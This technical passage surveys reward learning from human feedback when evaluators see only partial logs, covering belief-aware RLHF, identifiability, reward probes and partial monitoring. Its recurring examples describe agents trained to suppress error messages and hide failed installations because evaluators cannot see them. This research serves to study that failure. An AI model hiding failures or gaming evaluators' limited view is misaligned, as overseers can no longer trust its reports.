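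With deterministic observations, O always has the required rank because the learner can determine each log from the trajectory. The condition also holds for logging software that loses half of all CUDA error messages. With this software, the evaluator prefers a visible failure to an innocent stop in a fraction 0.310 of all comparisons. Half of the comparisons are between identical logs and contribute 0.25 to that figure. Doubling the remaining 0.06 recovers the 0.119 for comparisons in which the message survived.

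The condition on O fails if there are more possible logs than trajectories, for example because each log ends with one of many random greetings. But if the evaluator ignores the greetings, the learner can treat logs that differ only in the greeting as the same log, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### How much damage the ambiguity can do

Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the ambiguity keeps the evaluator from telling a disastrous action from a good one. Suppose the agent can clean up a disk (worth 1), wipe it (worth −10) or leave it alone (worth 0). Cleaning and wiping produce the same log, and an evaluator who sees it thinks there is a 0.1 probability that the agent wiped the disk. The evaluator therefore values this log at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1.

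Returns of −1 for cleaning and 8 for wiping give the same average, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 8 = −0.1. A learner that settles on these values will train the agent to wipe the disk. Lang and colleagues prove that this can happen whatever the true rewards are, provided the evaluator considers both explanations possible. Each of the two look-alike actions is best under some return function compatible with the feedback.

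A correct model of the evaluator can even make the outcome worse. In another example, actions a and b look the same and are both worth 0, while c looks different and is worth 1. The standard learner gives a and b their average value of 0 and correctly chooses c. If the evaluator thinks a and b are equally likely, a belief-aware learner could assign 2 to a and −2 to b, since these also average 0, and would then choose a.

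A belief-aware learner might not choose such values in practice, because the theorem describes only which return functions fit the feedback, and the learner's algorithm determines which of them it selects. Many algorithms are biased towards small or simple solutions. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which the learner lacks access to the state. It adds a regularisation term that keeps the estimate well defined when the data leave some directions undetermined, and its error bound includes the resulting bias. Such a term yields a single answer, but the feedback gives no reason to think that it is the right one.

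### Removing ambiguity with knowledge about values

Prior knowledge about what the evaluator could plausibly want adds information. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses it for learning from demonstrations, assuming that rewards seldom change over time or depend on only a few features. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) builds it into a general version of the ambiguity that also drops the unrealistic belief matrix over whole trajectories.

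In this model, the evaluator judges a trajectory by its features, such as whether code is valid or contains a vulnerability. Each feature has a true strength in each trajectory, but the evaluator infers these strengths from an observation and may get them wrong. The evaluator's opinion is the sum of the believed strengths, weighted by how much they like each feature. The learner knows both the true and the believed strengths and has to find the weights. The main analysis assumes that the evaluator reports opinions as numbers, and an appendix covers comparisons.

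The ambiguity is now the set of changes in the return produced by weight changes that prior knowledge allows and that leave all opinions the same. If prior knowledge rules nothing out, the return is identifiable exactly when the true feature list of every possible trajectory is a combination of the lists the evaluator believes in. Lang and Forré call such a model complete.

One of their examples shows that an evaluator can make mistakes without spoiling the inference. An evaluator judges four blocks of code by vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability that the evaluator does not notice. Since the evaluator believes all four blocks are free of vulnerabilities, the feedback contains no information about how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, and a return function that rewards them fits the data as well as the true one.

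If we add a fifth block whose vulnerability the evaluator notices, the learner can infer the weight on vulnerabilities. The evaluator believes this block is otherwise the same as the misjudged one, so the difference between the two ratings comes from the vulnerability. The evaluator still misjudges the earlier block, but the learner knows this and treats that rating as an opinion about safe code. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to observe every item fully, as long as they recognise each relevant feature in at least one item. If the evaluator never recognised a vulnerability, rating more code would not help the learner infer this weight.

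In another example, prior knowledge makes up for a missing observation. A child rates stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling and moral lessons, but none of them is scary, so the learner cannot tell from the ratings how much the child likes scary stories. If the learner already knows that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, it can calculate the weight for scariness from the weight for moral lessons.

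The same approach applies to the CUDA agent. Suppose the learner assumes that a working toolkit is worth the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. This removes the trade between the two kinds of success and reduces the rank of Γ from 6 to 5. If the evaluator's suspicion differs between the two ambiguous logs, the rank of B·Γ is also 5, so the return is identifiable. If the suspicions are equal, the rank of B·Γ is 4, and the trade between hidden failures and stops remains.

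The assumption is true in Lang and colleagues' model, where both kinds of success have a reward of 10. But a real user might object to an agent that was prepared to hide errors, even if none occurred. The learner would then assign both kinds of success the average of their two rewards, and no feedback on these logs could show that this was wrong.

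## Correcting the learner with a model of the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and colleagues show how to build the belief matrix B into ordinary RLHF. The learner still fits a reward function to comparisons and then trains a policy on it, but the learner predicts each choice from what the evaluator would believe after reading the two logs.

### The belief-aware loss

Each comparison in the data consists of two logs, o and o′, and a choice μ, which is 1 if the evaluator preferred o and 0 if they preferred o′. The learner starts with some reward function R_θ, where θ stands for the numbers it can adjust. The matrix Γ turns R_θ into a return for every trajectory, and B averages these returns into an expected return for every log. The Boltzmann rule then gives the predicted probability of a choice:

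P_θ(o ≻ o′) = σ(β((B·Γ·R_θ)(o) − (B·Γ·R_θ)(o′)))

The learner adjusts θ to make the following quantity, averaged over all comparisons, as small as possible:

−μ · ln P_θ(o ≻ o′) − (1 − μ) · ln P_θ(o′ ≻ o)

This is the cross-entropy loss that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, except that the predicted probabilities depend on B. Once the loss stops falling, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the best policy under the fitted rewards.

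In the NumPy example, the distrustful evaluator thinks there is only a 0.1 probability that a log mentioning just Python hides a quiet installation. Leaving out Python's own reward, this log is worth 0.5 to them and a visible NumPy failure is worth −1, so they prefer the Python log with probability σ(1.5) ≈ 0.818. If the learner currently values a quiet installation at 3 instead of 5 and has everything else right, it predicts a probability of σ(1.3) ≈ 0.786.

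The evaluator chooses the Python log more often than the learner predicted, so the learner has to raise its estimated return for a trajectory that could have produced that log. The loss divides this correction in proportion to the evaluator's beliefs, with nine tenths going to the trajectory where the agent stopped and one tenth to the quiet installation. Other comparisons hold the estimate for stopping in place, so the estimate for the quiet installation rises until it reaches 5. A standard learner would apply the whole correction to the trajectory that actually occurred.

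With unlimited data, the loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions whose returns are feedback-compatible. These returns therefore differ from the true returns only by a constant and an element of the ambiguity (Proposition C.5). This is because cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The result requires that the learner knows B and β, that every possible log appears in the data, and that R_θ can represent any reward function.

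The proposition describes the minima of the loss, but an algorithm still has to find one. If R_θ stores one number per state, the loss is convex, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will not get stuck above the minimum. This is not guaranteed if R_θ is a neural network.

### An experiment with a synthetic evaluator

Lang and colleagues tested the procedure on the CUDA and NumPy examples, with a penalty of r = 1 for concealment or verbosity. They simulated the evaluator with the Boltzmann rule and the true belief matrix. Both learners assigned a reward to each state and fitted these rewards by logistic regression to the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of trajectories (eight trajectories form 28 pairs). Training lasted 300 epochs, each a pass through 13.5 shuffled copies of the 28 pairs, or 113,400 updates in total. They then used value iteration, an exact method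 for small problems, to find the best policy under the fitted rewards.

All policies began by installing the drivers or Python. The table shows what they did next and the evaluator's average errors about the belief-aware learner's policy.

| Setting | Best action | Standard learner | Belief-aware learner | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | ordinary logging | suppress errors | suppress errors | 1.5 | 0 |
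| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | stop | ordinary logging | stop | 0 | 5.4 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_D = 0.9 | default logging | stop | default logging | 0 | 0.25 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_D = 0.1 | default logging | verbose logging | default logging | 0 | 2.25 |

The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three settings and the standard learner in none. Lang and colleagues repeated the training ten times, and every run gave the same policies.

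In all three cases where the correction succeeds, the evaluator underrates the corrected agent. When CUDA installations seldom work, the corrected agent rightly stops and has an apparent value of −4.4, while the standard learner's agent makes a pointless attempt and has −2.5. The correction also lowers the apparent value in both NumPy settings, from 4.5 to 1.75 with the trusting evaluator and from 1.5 to −0.25 with the distrustful one. A developer comparing the two learners by user ratings would conclude each time that the correction had made the agent worse.

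The experiment was easy for the belief-aware learner because the evaluator gave feedback according to the same formula the learner used to interpret it, the learner had the correct B, and exact probabilities removed sampling error. The results therefore confirm that the optimisation works as the theory predicts, but they give no evidence about human evaluators.

### Why the correction failed once and was lucky once

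Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first CUDA setting to ambiguity. The second setting is also ambiguous, and they consider the learner's success there luck.

In the CUDA example, the belief-aware loss cannot rule out G_obs, the standard learner's answer. All trajectories that could have produced a given log have the same apparent return, so averaging their apparent returns gives the same number, and B·G_obs = B·G. An evaluator whose true return was G_obs would therefore make the same choices. A learner that fits state rewards can still reject G_obs if no state rewards produce it. This happens in the NumPy example, where G_obs would require installing Python to have one value if the agent then stops and another if NumPy then visibly fails. In the CUDA example, where the evaluator is equally suspicious of both ambiguous logs, some state rewards do produce G_obs, and their loss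 is as low as that of the true rewards.

Which compatible reward function the learner chooses then depends on its initial rewards and how it updates them. If all rewards start at zero and the learner uses plain gradient descent, it will reach the compatible reward function with the smallest sum of squares. The table gives the resulting returns for p_W = 0.5, relative to an agent that stops after installing the drivers.

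| Outcome after the drivers | True return | Learned at p_H = 0.5 | Learned at p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works | 10 | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| visible failure | −5 | −3.1 | −6.0 |
| hidden failure | −6 | −2.2 | −7.2 |

At p_H = 0.5, the learner assigns a higher reward to a hidden failure than to a visible one, so it trains the agent to suppress errors. At p_H = 0.9, it ranks the failures correctly. An attempt with ordinary logging that succeeds one time in ten is then worth 0.1 × 9.0 − 0.9 × 6.0 = −4.5, so the agent stops. Lang and colleagues found the same policies, although they used a different optimiser, Adam, which may have led to different rewards.

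The lucky setting also left more room for error. A learner that values both kinds of success equally finds the best policy there whenever it rates a hidden failure more than 2.1 points below stopping. In the setting where it failed, it would have had to rate a hidden failure between 4 and 11 points below stopping. The runs also agreed in the ambiguous settings, so ten identical runs do not show that feedback determined the answer. Comparing the ranks of Γ and B·Γ before training would have revealed the ambiguity.

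### When the belief matrix is slightly wrong

Nobody will ever know B exactly. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.4 shows that, if there is no ambiguity, a small error in B causes only a limited error in the inferred returns. Suppose the learner uses B + Δ instead of B, and chooses the returns G̃ whose expected values under B + Δ come closest to the evaluator's actual opinions. If the norm of Δ is at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

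‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · XY(12XY² + 1)

For a list of returns, ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, and for a matrix it is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Y is the norm of B when applied only to returns that some reward function can produce. X is 1/m², where m is the smallest fraction to which B shrinks any change in returns. The largest term in the bound contains X², so if m is 1/10, this term contains a factor of 10,000. The same bound applies to the error in any policy's value, because a policy's value is an average of returns.

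The constant is large when the feedback only just determines the return. In the CUDA example with suspicions of 0.5 and 0.6, a learner that assumes both kinds of success are worth the same calculates the harm of a hidden failure by dividing 0.6 by the difference between the suspicions, so it gets 0.6/0.1 = 6. A learner that used 0.65 for the second suspicion would get 0.6/0.15 = 4, and would also infer a harm of 4 for a visible failure. If it overestimated the suspicion by any more, it would infer that hiding a failure is better than reporting it, and at p = 0.5 it would train the agent to suppress errors.

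The NumPy example can be just as sensitive. With the distrustful evaluator, the learner divides 0.5 by p_D to find the worth of a quiet installation. If it uses 0.125 for p_D instead of the true 0.1, the result is 4, the same as for a verbose installation, and with any larger p_D it chooses verbose logging. With the trusting evaluator, it divides 4.5 by p_D, which gives at least 4.5 for any probability, so it always chooses default logging, however wrong its model of this evaluator's trust.

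The status light from the previous section, which is right two times in three, is simple enough to calculate the bound in full. Its belief matrix B leaves the average of the two returns, −1 and 2, unchanged and shrinks their difference to a third, so ‖B‖ = 1 and ‖B⁻¹‖ = 3. The length of the return vector is √5 ≈ 2.24. With X = 9 and Y = 1, the general theorem limits the value error to about 2,200ρ. For square matrices with an inverse, Lang and colleagues give a tighter bound (Remark C.24), which holds here for ρ up to 1/6:

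|J̃(π) − J(π)| ≤ 2ρ · ‖B‖ · ‖G‖ · ‖B⁻¹‖² ≈ 2ρ × 1 × 2.24 × 9 ≈ 40ρ

The two actions lead to different outcomes, and their values differ by 3. In the worst case, the learner overrates the worse action by 40ρ and underrates the better one by the same amount, so the bound guarantees the right order only if 80ρ is less than 3, or ρ is below about 0.037. If the learner is wrong by ε about how reliable the evaluator thinks the light is, ρ equals 2ε, so the guarantee covers errors of less than two percentage points.

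In this example, the learner can tolerate much larger errors than the bound guarantees. A learner that thinks the evaluator trusts the light with probability q infers a gap of 1/(2q − 1) between the two outcomes. This gap is 5 at q = 0.6 and 2.5 at q = 0.7, compared with the true gap of 3, but the learner ranks the working toolkit higher for any q above 0.5. The ranking therefore stays correct up to ρ = 1/3, nine times the guaranteed limit. The bound has to allow for errors in the most damaging direction in every problem, so it is a poor estimate of a typical error's effect.

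### Where the belief matrix could come from

Lang and colleagues see no easy way to obtain B. A modeller could write it down, but beliefs differ from person to person. For a perfectly rational evaluator, Bayes' rule would determine most of B, but someone would still have to specify which policies the evaluator expected before seeing any logs. The learner could also train a generative model to produce the trajectories an evaluator would imagine after seeing a log, but this would require data on what evaluators believe.

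It would be convenient if the learner could infer these beliefs from the same choices that reveal the evaluator's values. A small calculation shows why this fails. Suppose the learner already knows that a visible CUDA failure is 5 points worse than stopping. Comparisons with the log that mentions only the drivers then reveal that the evaluator takes 3 points off for the possibility of a hidden failure. These 3 points are the product of the suspicion and the harm:

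| Suspicion p_H | Harm of a hidden failure | Points taken off | Worse than a visible failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 9 | 3 | yes |
| 1/2 | 6 | 3 | yes |
| 3/4 | 4 | 3 | no |

Evaluators with any of these combinations would give the same feedback, but the first two would want the agent to report its errors, while the third would prefer that it didn't.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases, errors and false beliefs. An observer knows the person's behaviour in every situation and tries to infer both parts. Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour. The proof takes one line,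 because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour regardless.

A natural reply is that nobody would take such a planner seriously and that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and reward function. They argue that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

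- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is for doing whatever they in fact do.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function punishes whatever they in fact do.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of someone's values and biases contains more information, so it should be more complex. Reversing both the values and the biases in that account also gives a person who wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it, and this explanation is about as simple as the original.

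The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the first theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. They also describe methods that infer preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. These methods work by allowing only a few kinds of bias, an assumption about the person that the behaviour alone cannot justify.

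The Boltzmann rule makes an assumption of this kind by requiring β to be positive. Changing the sign of both β and G leaves every choice probability the same, so without this requirement the data would fit an evaluator who dislikes broken systems and an evaluator who likes them but tends to choose what they like less equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and consider them unavoidable. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests they share many of these assumptions.

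Lang and colleagues' theorems are consistent with this result because they take B and β as given. To estimate B, a developer would need evidence about beliefs that does not come from preferences. For example, the developer could ask evaluators how likely they think it is that the agent hid a failure. If they answered one half in the CUDA example, the learner could divide the 3 points by 0.5 to get a harm of 6. The developer would then be assuming that evaluators can report their beliefs accurately, instead of assuming that B is known.

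### Covering the evaluator's beliefs with a broader model

In Lang and Forré's feature-based model, the learner would normally need to know the evaluator's own list of features. They prove that it can use a different list if the resulting model covers the true model. One model covers another if, for any values the evaluator might have, it can reproduce both the true returns of all trajectories and the evaluator's opinions of all observations with a single set of feature weights.

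If a covering model is also complete, which means that feedback leaves no ambiguity in it, every set of weights that fits the evaluator's opinions gives the true return (Theorem 3.2). Because the model covers the true one, some set of weights fits both the opinions and the true return. Any other set that fits the opinions differs from this one by a change that does not affect the opinions, and in a complete model such a change does not affect the returns either.

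There is a tradeoff between coverage and completeness. A broader model can represent more evaluators, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator wants the hand to press the button but watches from below, so they cannot see how high either one is. They do not care about the orientation of the scene.

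One model treats all 16 arrangements of hand and button as different but requires mirrored and rotated arrangements to have the same reward. It covers this evaluator and is complete. Without the symmetry requirement, the model still covers the evaluator but is no longer complete. The learner could then reward pressing in one arrangement and punish it equally in the same arrangement turned upside down. The evaluator cannot tell the two apart, so no feedback would contradict this.

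For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a large neural network as the list of features. The procedure needs a capable version of the network, which receives full trajectories, and a second version that stands in for the evaluator and receives only the observations. The learner fits a linear function, called a reward probe, that predicts the evaluator's ratings from the stand-in's activations. It then applies the same probe to the capable network's activations to calculate the return of each full trajectory, and trains the policy on those returns.

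Coverage holds if one fixed linear translation turns both networks' activations into the evaluator's features (Theorem 3.5). The translation must give the features a trajectory really has when applied to the capable network, and the features the evaluator believes the trajectory has when applied to the stand-in. As evidence that such translations may exist, Lang and Forré cite sparse autoencoders, which use a linear map to extract interpretable features from a network's activations.

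The capable network has to recognise everything that matters to the evaluator, including things the evaluator could not check. Lang and Forré's example is an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, whose correctness the evaluator may not be competent to judge.

The stand-in, by contrast, must miss whatever the evaluator misses. Suppose the timestamps in a CUDA log reveal whether the agent attempted the installation, but the evaluator ignores them. A stand-in that used the timestamps would distinguish hidden failures from innocent stops. Because the evaluator rates both the same, the probe would wrongly indicate that the evaluator does not mind hidden failures, the same error the standard learner makes.

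Lang and Forré propose three ways to obtain a suitable stand-in. If even a very capable reader could not recover the missing information from the observations, the capable network can serve as its own stand-in. The method is then almost ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives only the evaluator's observations while it is trained on their feedback, and full trajectories afterwards. It might learn to penalize errors the evaluator could see, and then also penalize errors that appear only in the full trajectories.

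When the evaluator also lacks the skill to understand what they see, a developer could prompt or fine-tune the network to think like a typical human evaluator. Lang and Forré call this idea speculative, because a network that imitates a person's answers may not share that person's beliefs internally. Researchers have sometimes been able to tell from a network's activations whether a statement was true, even when the network's output was false. But Binz and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict how people behave in psychology experiments and found that its activations also helped to predict brain activity in people doing the same task. The remaining proposal is to use an earlier version of the network from partway through training. That version would be less capable, but it would not necessarily make the same mistakes as the evaluator.

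The guarantee also assumes that evaluators give numerical ratings. Comparisons determine ratings only up to a constant, so a probe trained on them can end up with weights that shift every predicted rating by the same amount. The shift is harmless if the feature strengths add up to the same total in every observation and every trajectory, because all returns then shift equally. Network activations normally have no fixed total, so the different weights could raise some returns more than others and change which policy is best. Lang and Forré leave it to experiments to determine how much this matters.

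Their paper contains no experiments, and they describe the whole proposal as preliminary. It also has no counterpart to Theorem 5.4 for models that cover the evaluator's beliefs only approximately, and approximate coverage is the most one could expect from a neural network. A first test could use tasks in which experimenters know the full trajectory and hide part of it from the evaluator. They could then check whether the probe, trained only on the visible part, ranks complete trajectories as the evaluator does after seeing everything.

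## How much data and how accurate a model recovery needs

The rank test and the belief-aware loss both assume exact choice probabilities, which would take unlimited comparisons to learn. A real learner estimates them from the frequencies in a limited number of comparisons. When the evaluator's feedback barely reflects some outcome, small errors in these estimates cause large errors in the inferred returns.

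In the NumPy example, the learner estimates the worth of a quiet installation by dividing the difference between two estimated gaps by p_D, the evaluator's probability that NumPy was installed quietly. With n comparisons of a pair, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1/√(n·q(1 − q)), where q is the probability of choosing the first log. Suppose β = 1, Python is worth 1 and p_D = 0.1. After 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of 0.11, and dividing by 0.1 raises this to 1.1. A quiet installation is worth 5 and a verbose one 4, so the learner will often rank them wrongly. It needs about 4,700 comparisons of each pair to reduce two standard errors to 1, the difference in worth. If p_D were 0.01, the learner would need about 410,000.

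This calculation assumes that the learner sees every state and knows p_D exactly. Most finite-data results divide the information between learner and evaluator differently.

### A learner that has to estimate the state

In Zolnouri and Cayci's model, the learner does not see the state. It calculates a belief, which gives each possible state a probability, from a log of observations and actions and a learned model of how states change and what observations they produce. The evaluator's choices follow the beliefs that a perfect model would give for the same log, so the evaluator is also uncertain about the state, but only the learner's model is wrong. In Lang and colleagues' model, by contrast, the learner sees more than the evaluator.

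An error in the learned model propagates to the reward in steps. Suppose a service is worth 2 when it works and −1 when it is broken, and a status light is right three times in four. In the learner's model, the light is right only two times in three.

- **Belief.** If both states are equally likely beforehand, a light that shows "working" should raise the probability that the service works to 0.75. The learner raises it to 0.667.
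- **Features.** The learner describes an episode by features, averaged over the states it considers possible and added up over all steps. The only feature here is whether the service works. Between an episode with a "working" light and one with a "broken" light, this feature should differ by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, but the learner calculates 0.333.
- **Reward.** The evaluator's choices reflect a gap of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The learner divides 1.5 by 0.333 and concludes that a working service is worth 4.5 more than a broken one, instead of 3.

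More comparisons only make the learner more certain of 4.5.

The model also leaves out hindsight, because the value it assigns to each step depends only on the log up to that step. Someone who reads the whole log and sees CUDA working at the end can infer that an earlier, silent driver installation succeeded.

### When errors in the belief stay small

Each new belief starts from the previous one, so errors could build up over a long episode. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded on average if

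α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Both κ_P and κ_Φ measure overlap between probability distributions. If the same action is taken in two different states, each possible next state has two probabilities, one for each starting state. The overlap is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller probability. κ_P is the smallest such overlap across all pairs of states and all actions. Similarly, κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states.

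Suppose the service restarts every night and works the next night with probability 0.55 if it works now and 0.45 if it is broken. The overlap is 0.45 + 0.45, so κ_P = 0.9. For the light, the overlap is 0.25 + 0.25, so κ_Φ = 0.5 and α = 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25.

The theorem bounds the expected belief error after t steps by the error the faulty model can add in one step times (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α). At α = 0.25 this factor never exceeds 1.33. In a four-state example from the paper, κ_P = 0.71 and κ_Φ = 0.32, so α = 0.88 and the factor can reach about 8. If the light shows "working" on three nights in a row, our learner's belief is off by 0.083 on the first night and 0.087 on the other two.

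A high κ_P helps because the system's state soon stops depending on its past, so old errors lose their influence. A high κ_Φ also helps, because observations that carry little information about the state barely change the belief and so cannot amplify an error in it. The theorem bounds how far the learner's belief is from the exact belief, which may itself be very uncertain.

The current state of software usually depends on its earlier states. If the service stays in its current state with probability 0.95, κ_P falls to 0.1 and α rises to 2.25. The condition then holds only if the light is right less than 52% of the time. In the CUDA example, some pairs of states never lead to the same next state, so κ_P = 0 and α is at least 1 whatever the log contains.

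The beliefs do not necessarily go wrong when the condition fails. With the persistent service and three "working" signals, the errors are 0.083, 0.100 and 0.081, so they do not build up here either. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic systems, which include most software installations.

### Three sources of error in the reward

Their main theorem (6.9) limits the error in the learned reward weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

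√d/(ρ√n) + T·b·ε/(ρ√ζ) + r√ζ

The first part is sampling error, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. The second comes from the faulty model, where ε is the average belief error, T is the number of steps and b is the maximum size of the features at one step. The third is the bias from regularisation, where ζ is the regularisation strength and r is the largest size allowed for the reward weights. More comparisons reduce only the first part. The theorem sets ζ roughly in proportion to ε, so the other two parts shrink with √ε. Halving them therefore requires cutting the belief error to a quarter.

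The factor ρ makes the bound very sensitive to the length of episodes:

1/ρ = 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ, with x = 2T·b·r

Here x is the largest possible gap between two returns. In the paper's reward experiment x = 2, so 1/ρ is about 9.5. If episodes were ten times as long and nothing else changed, x would be 20 and 1/ρ would be about 485 million. Large gaps are hard to measure because the evaluator almost always makes the same choice when the gap is large.

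But the guarantee for ε requires long episodes. With α = 0.25, 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, one term in the guarantee is 2.8 for ten-step episodes, even though a belief error can't exceed 1. The term falls to 0.1 only at about 280 steps. The two requirements are compatible only if each step matters less in longer episodes.

Zolnouri and Cayci tested the parts of the chain separately on synthetic problems. In the first experiment, with 20 states and 25 steps, they compared beliefs from a true model with beliefs from a slightly altered one. The error rose at first and then levelled off, and it settled higher for larger α. It also grew roughly in proportion to the size of the alteration.

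The second experiment estimated the model from logs using a form of expectation–maximisation, which alternates between inferring the hidden states and improving the model. It used 80,000 logs of 200 steps, plus 25,000 to set up the algorithm. After 20 rounds, the median error fell to 42% of its starting value. The starting point was already close to the truth, and the experiment included only five models, all of which had passed checks for favourable conditions. Estimating the model could therefore take far more data than learning the reward.

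The third experiment took the belief error as given, between 0.05 and 0.30, and varied the number of comparisons from 10 to 50,000. The reward error fell with more comparisons, was generally larger for larger belief errors, and always stayed below the theorem's bound. But the bound was too loose to be exceeded, because even at the smallest belief error its second and third parts add up to about 8, while no estimate the algorithm could return would have an error above about 4.4. The measure of error also includes ζ, which the experiment raised along with the belief error. This alone can make the same mistake in the weights appear up to 2.7 times as large at 0.30 as at 0.05. When the error is measured in ordinary distance, which the paper also reports, the curves for different belief errors sometimes cross.

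### Evaluators with hidden moods and hidden context

A learner that sees the whole environment may still not know what shapes the feedback. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator with an internal state that the learner never sees, such as growing frustration with a text. In the paper's main results, a fixed rule determines the internal state from the history, and the learner must find that rule within a known class.

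A learner that ignores such states can lose value in every episode. For example, a user might want the agent to ask for permission until they say yes, and never after that. If they have an even chance of saying yes at each step, an agent that remembers the history can satisfy them every time, but one that considers only the current state and the step number satisfies them at most three quarters of the time.

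For learners that do use the history, Kausik and colleagues prove bounds on regret, the total value lost compared with following the best policy from the start. Their algorithm's regret grows with √n over n episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. How fast it shrinks can depend on when feedback arrives. For example, a learner opening a six-digit lock needs to try at most 60 settings if a reliable click follows each correct digit, but may have to try a million combinations without clicks.

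When evaluators see only a log, the internal state in this result can be the evaluator's belief about what happened, since with deterministic observations that belief follows from the history. The reward in the model is then the apparent return G_obs, so the finite-data guarantee covers reaching the highest apparent value but not the true value. For the CUDA agent at p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5, the bound would guarantee that a learner with enough feedback comes to suppress error messages.

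Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the more general case of hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the learner's data, such as who gave an answer or which instructions they followed. They prove that ordinary preference learning in this case ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option wins against each of the others. If the context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, this ranking usually agrees with the ranking by average worth.

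In other cases the two can conflict. Suppose that 80% of users find a warning slightly annoying and lose 1 each, while the other 20% need it and gain 10 each. The warning is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, but 80% of comparisons go against it. If the minority gained only 2 each, the average would be −0.4 but the comparisons would be the same, because each user in this model always picks what they prefer, however strong the preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can therefore always recover the order of average worth, even from unlimited comparisons.

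If observations are random and nobody stored the log an evaluator read, that log is also hidden context. Even then, Lang and colleagues' learner, which knows the observation probabilities and B, can sometimes recover the return.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest detecting hidden context by estimating a range of values for each option. They tested this on chatbot data in which half of the labels rewarded helpfulness and half harmlessness. In one version, the model estimated that the visible options explained 89% of the variation in value when it was trained on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% on the mixture. Judging answers by the low end of their range also made harmful answers less likely to win. A standard model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 13.4% for the best model that used the low end. But the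 method would probably miss a hidden CUDA failure, because the evaluator reads the same log every time and judges it by the same beliefs, so there is no unusual disagreement to detect.

### Partial monitoring

An older theory, partial monitoring, describes a learner that never sees its losses. In the version in *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013), the learner chooses an action in each round while the environment chooses an outcome. One known table gives the loss for each combination of action and outcome, and another gives the signal the learner receives. A typical case is a seller who learns only whether a customer bought at the asking price, not how much more they would have paid.

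Suppose a reviewer receives one piece of work per round and must accept it or redo it. Accepting bad work or redoing good work incurs a loss of 1, and the right choice incurs no loss. How fast worst-case regret grows depends on what reveals the quality of the work. The table uses Bartók and colleagues' four classes and leaves out constants.

| What reveals the quality | Class | Growth of regret | After a million rounds |
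|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, because redoing always costs 2 | trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Redoing the work | easy | √n | 1,000 |
| Only an inspection that always costs 1 | hard | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Nothing | hopeless | n | 1,000,000 |

If we list the loss for good work first and the loss for bad work second, accepting has losses (0, 1) and redoing has losses (1, 0). To choose between them, the reviewer must estimate the average of their difference, (−1, 1). A signal that is the same for good and bad work corresponds to (1, 1), and no multiple of this gives (−1, 1). An inspection provides both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and subtracting the first from the second gives (−1, 1).

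A game is globally observable if the learner can build the loss difference between any two actions from the signals of all actions in this way. Two actions are neighbours if a small change in the frequencies of outcomes can make either one the best choice. A game is locally observable if, for any two neighbours, the learner can build the loss difference using only the signals of actions that are among the best wherever those two tie for best. Easy games are locally observable, hard games are only globally observable, and hopeless games are neither.

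The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. Making m inspections adds a loss of m. The reviewer's estimate is then off by about 1/√m, and acting on it for n rounds can add a loss of about n/√m. The two losses are equal when m = n^(2/3). In an easy game, the learner gets the information from actions that are worth taking anyway.

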